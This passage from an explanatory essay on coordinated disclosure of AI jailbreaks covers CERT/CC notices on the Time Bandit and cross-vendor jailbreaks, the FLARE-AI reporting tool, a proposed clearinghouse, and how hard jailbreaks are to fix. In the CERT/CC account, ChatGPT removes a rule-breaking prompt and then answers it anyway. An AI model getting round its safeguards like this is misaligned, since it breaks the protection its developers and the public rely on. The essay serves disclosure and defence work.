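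Kuszmar eventually reported the jailbreak through CERT/CC's online system, according to SC Media. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December and published its notice 45 days later, on 30 January. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) records that its staff reproduced the jailbreak several times. Each time, ChatGPT removed their prompt for breaking the rules and then answered it anyway. An OpenAI spokesperson thanked Kuszmar for disclosing his findings, and CERT/CC wrote that the company had mitigated the weakness.

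CERT/CC gave Kuszmar independent confirmation, a publication date, and credit under his name. It also got a response from OpenAI. But its public notice described the method in enough detail for a patient reader to try it. Publishing that much detail was defensible if OpenAI's fix worked, though the notice doesn't report a retest after the fix.

Kuszmar's next report was a harder test, because the jailbreak worked on eight services with almost identical wording. CERT/CC combined it with a related jailbreak from another researcher, Jacob Liddle, in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). CERT/CC notified five companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published on 25 April. The first five companies had 50 days to respond before publication, but X had only 17.

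CERT/CC wrote that various companies had sent statements and changed their services, but its notice includes only DeepSeek's statement. DeepSeek considered the reported problem a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in its system's architecture. The notice lists Microsoft's Copilot among the affected services but gives no date for notifying Microsoft. CERT/CC is an experienced coordinator, but it evidently found it hard to handle so many companies on one timetable.

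CERT/CC judged the two jailbreaks to be "of low severity on their own", whereas Kuszmar had been much more alarmed by his first discovery. A finder's distress doesn't show how dangerous a finding is, though he may have had reason to worry about what the answers contained. A second opinion within days might have spared him some of those weeks.

Kuszmar (2026) described his findings in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, published that July in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He argued that jailbreaks working on nearly all the major models revealed a problem with the whole industry. He called for slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale safety research before companies build these systems further into society. CERT/CC can get a company to deal with a particular jailbreak, but it cannot bring about changes like these.

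### Legal exposure and safe harbour

Researchers who report a jailbreak usually have to admit to testing that may have breached the model's terms of use. Longpre and colleagues therefore proposed in 2024 that developers offer a safe harbour from account bans and lawsuits.

Longpre and Appel (2025) expanded the proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, which introduced a paper by 34 experts in machine learning, law, security and policy. That paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, named three obstacles: little culture of reporting flaws, too few channels, and no legal protection for outside evaluators.

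Companies have adopted only part of this. In its public security bounty, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules. But Anthropic alone decides what counts as good faith, and the promise doesn't mention closing researchers' accounts. The bounty is for flaws in the company's infrastructure and code, so someone who emails a jailbreak can't be sure the promise applies to them.

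The rules also make it hard to set a deadline. Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. Reports must be unconditional and free of threats, so a researcher who plans to publish after 90 days should state the date and ask for nothing in return. Even then, they may lose the safe harbour if they publish without permission.

No company can protect a researcher from criminal law. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, possessing or sending those images may be a crime, even though they are synthetic. Only one of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues studied gave guidance on this. A researcher who finds such a flaw should not collect examples to prove it, and should ask the appropriate authorities how to report it.

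### One form for several recipients

Longpre and colleagues released FLARE-AI, a free tool for reporting AI flaws, in July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that without the tool, filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

Ines, the reader whose sentence made three library chatbots give away endings, could report the flaw with this form. Its first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If she answered yes to the last question, the form would stop the normal process and direct her to the authorities. Ines answers yes only to the second, so the form shows her questions about malicious use, along with the six fields everyone must complete. She can fill in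 up to 30 fields if she wants to give more detail, such as which version of each chatbot she tested.

FLARE-AI turns her answers into a report that other organisations' software can read. She can download it and send it herself, in which case the tool keeps no copy, or she can choose recipients from a list of developers, coordinators and databases. If she chooses CERT/CC, its staff review the report and contact the affected companies if they think this is warranted. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC staff can also give the flaw a standard identification number, so that companies using the same technology can look it up.

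At its launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, so Ines would probably still have to write to the three suppliers herself. Longpre and colleagues planned to add more recipients and to study whether the tool leads people to report more flaws or leads companies to fix them sooner.

Making it easier to send a report to many inboxes could also multiply bad reports. Anthropic already closes reports from automated scanners or AI systems if they describe false or merely theoretical flaws, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the distribution system. They also warn that collecting unrepaired flaws in one place would attract attackers. FLARE-AI therefore doesn't store reports centrally, but the organisations that receive them still have to keep them safe.

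### The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose

FLARE-AI can deliver a report, but it doesn't judge how serious the flaw is or make anyone fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse to take over much of this work.

Under their plan, a researcher could submit a jailbreak at any time of year, after passing an identity check and signing a narrower NDA than today's. The clearinghouse would grade the jailbreak against a published standard that all the leading developers had helped write. Outside specialists would check whether the most alarming answers were accurate. This check could have caught mistakes like the perfect score that Barton-Cooper's AI grader gave to an answer about a harmless virus.

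The clearinghouse would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. They would all be under an embargo long enough for a reasonable attempt at a fix, and the clearinghouse would help developers share test data and defences. Once the embargo ended, the researcher could publish with credit and collect a reward from a fund the developers had paid into. The clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

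The main advantage is that no developer could suppress a report or decide alone how serious it was. Customers could also use the published figures to compare companies that fix flaws in a week with those that take six months. This could put pressure on slow companies without revealing any prompts.

The identity check would make it harder for a criminal to pose as a researcher, but it might put off people who use a pseudonym, like Pliny. CERT/CC accepts anonymous reports. The clearinghouse could do the same for anyone who only wants to hand over a jailbreak, and check the identity only of people who want a reward or access to other material.

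The clearinghouse would also depend on companies that it might embarrass. Developers could refuse to join, withhold money after an unfavourable grade, or ignore the embargo timetable. A company that avoids acknowledging reports for fear of lawsuits would have a reason to stay out, because the clearinghouse's dated records would make it harder to claim ignorance. A legal requirement to take part might solve this, but the proposal relies mainly on voluntary commitments from developers.

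In the meantime, they suggest that developers narrow their NDAs, publish their grading standards, keep reporting channels open all year, and share jailbreak data through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sharing through the Forum would be the quickest way to warn several companies about a jailbreak, because its members have already agreed to exchange such information. Longpre and colleagues had found little evidence that developers shared reports with their competitors.

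### Telling the government

Proposals for reporting dangerous capabilities to government differ mainly in who makes the report. Anthropic has promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, which leaves the report to the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse through which officials would hear of a finding at the same time as developers. They also propose an exception to NDAs that would let the researcher go to the government directly.

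When a developer notifies officials, it provides technical detail and often a planned fix, but officials have to trust the company's account of its own weakness. A researcher's direct report avoids this problem, but officials may be unable to tell a serious finding from a minor one, and the Fable 5 suspension showed how disruptive a mistake could be. A clearinghouse would probably be the best of the three options if it existed, because it could attach an independent grade to the report. Until one exists, researchers should have the right to contact officials when a developer doesn't respond, even if they rarely use it.

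An executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a federal clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part. The clearinghouse could help with software flaws that AI models discover, but it is less clear whether it would accept a report of a jailbreak that produces advice on making a pathogen.

Laws on reporting incidents also leave a gap. Longpre and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and the US government's AI Action Plan are beginning to require incident reports but define an incident as something that has already happened. A researcher who discovers that a model could help somebody build a weapon has found a hazard, and would report it to prevent an incident. FLARE-AI accepts reports of hazards but doesn't prepare them for particular regulators.

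### How far the comparison with software holds

All these proposals borrow coordinated disclosure from software security. Google's main objection is that jailbreaks don't fit this approach, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It therefore argues that a reward programme is the wrong way to deal with them. The forum post on safety bounties quotes a similar reason from OpenAI, which called such problems "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes".

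Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing just a few examples. The classifier that Anthropic trained within weeks of the Amazon report is evidence for this, though it also raises more false alarms. But Anthropic writes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, and that probably no model can be made completely resistant to jailbreaks.

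A developer that can't fix the weakness behind a jailbreak can still block the reported version and watch for people using it. Google is right that no single report will make a model safe, but that is a weak reason to have no proper channel. Its argument is also more about whether to pay for jailbreaks than whether to accept them. A channel can work without rewards, as Anthropic's cyber programme does.

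The lack of a complete fix makes it harder to decide when an embargo should end. Programmers can usually show they have removed a software bug, but a developer that has patched a jailbreak may only have made it work less often, and a small change of wording could make it work again. An embargo that lasts until the flaw is gone might never end. It would be more practical to set a fixed date and have someone outside the company test the jailbreak, with small variations, shortly before publication.

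Public notices are also riskier for jailbreaks than for software flaws. A software company can often warn customers about a flaw without showing how to exploit it, and an attacker still has to write the code. With a jailbreak, a clear description of the weakness may be most of what an attacker needs, as it was with Icaro Lab's poems. A clearinghouse would have to publish less than CERT/CC did about Time Bandit, at least for jailbreaks that produce weapons information.

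A single faulty software component can end up in hundreds of products, and its maker can issue one repair for all of them. Companies whose models are vulnerable to the same jailbreak share no such component, so each has to develop its own fix. Some might finish in days and others might never start, so waiting for all of them would let the slowest company block publication. CERT/CC's decision to publish on one date, whether or not every company had responded, was probably the best available compromise, although X should have had more time.

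Open-weight models are harder still to fix, because nobody can recall the copies. Software has a milder form of this problem, since many people never update their computers. But keeping a jailbreak secret does little to protect open-weight models, because users can now easily remove the safety training. In The New York Times' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said that removing it had been very complicated a year earlier, but "Now you can just do it from your phone."

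A clearinghouse should notify the makers of open-weight models, who may strengthen their next release, but it shouldn't extend an embargo to protect copies that nobody can repair. A jailbreak may still need to stay secret if it also works on a better-protected model.

### Findings that no channel covers

Most reporting forms have a field for the system that has the flaw. Someone like the maker of DeepNude, whose program worked as intended, would have nothing useful to enter there. FLARE-AI's definition of a hazard is broad enough to include a dangerous tool, but the recipients of its reports mostly repair or record flaws in existing AI systems and could do little about an unreleased program.

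The maker of such a tool can sometimes find someone useful to report to by asking whose services the tool depends on. The makers of I-XRAY could have approached the face search engine and the address databases before posting their video, and Marta wrote to the video sites for the same reason. A tool that runs entirely on its user's computer may not depend on anyone else's service, but its maker can still ask a charity or professional body that works with the likely victims what they would need in order to prepare, as Marta did when she consulted Dele.

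People with capability ideas have the opposite problem, because many companies would be glad to hear from them. The companies that would adopt a new training method employ most of the experts best able to judge whether it works, so reporting the idea could cause the acceleration the researcher fears. CERT/CC, the bounties and the proposed clearinghouse don't suit these ideas either, because they exist to get weaknesses repaired and a capability idea has no weakness to repair.

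A government AI institute could receive such ideas more safely because it has no commercial product to improve, but none is known to invite them. Its most useful service would be to tell researchers whether an idea is already well known, because Beren Millidge often recognised supposedly dangerous secrets from published papers. Its staff could answer from public research without revealing anything confidential. If they also knew that a company was using an unpublished idea, they would have to be more careful, because even answering yes would reveal the company's secret.
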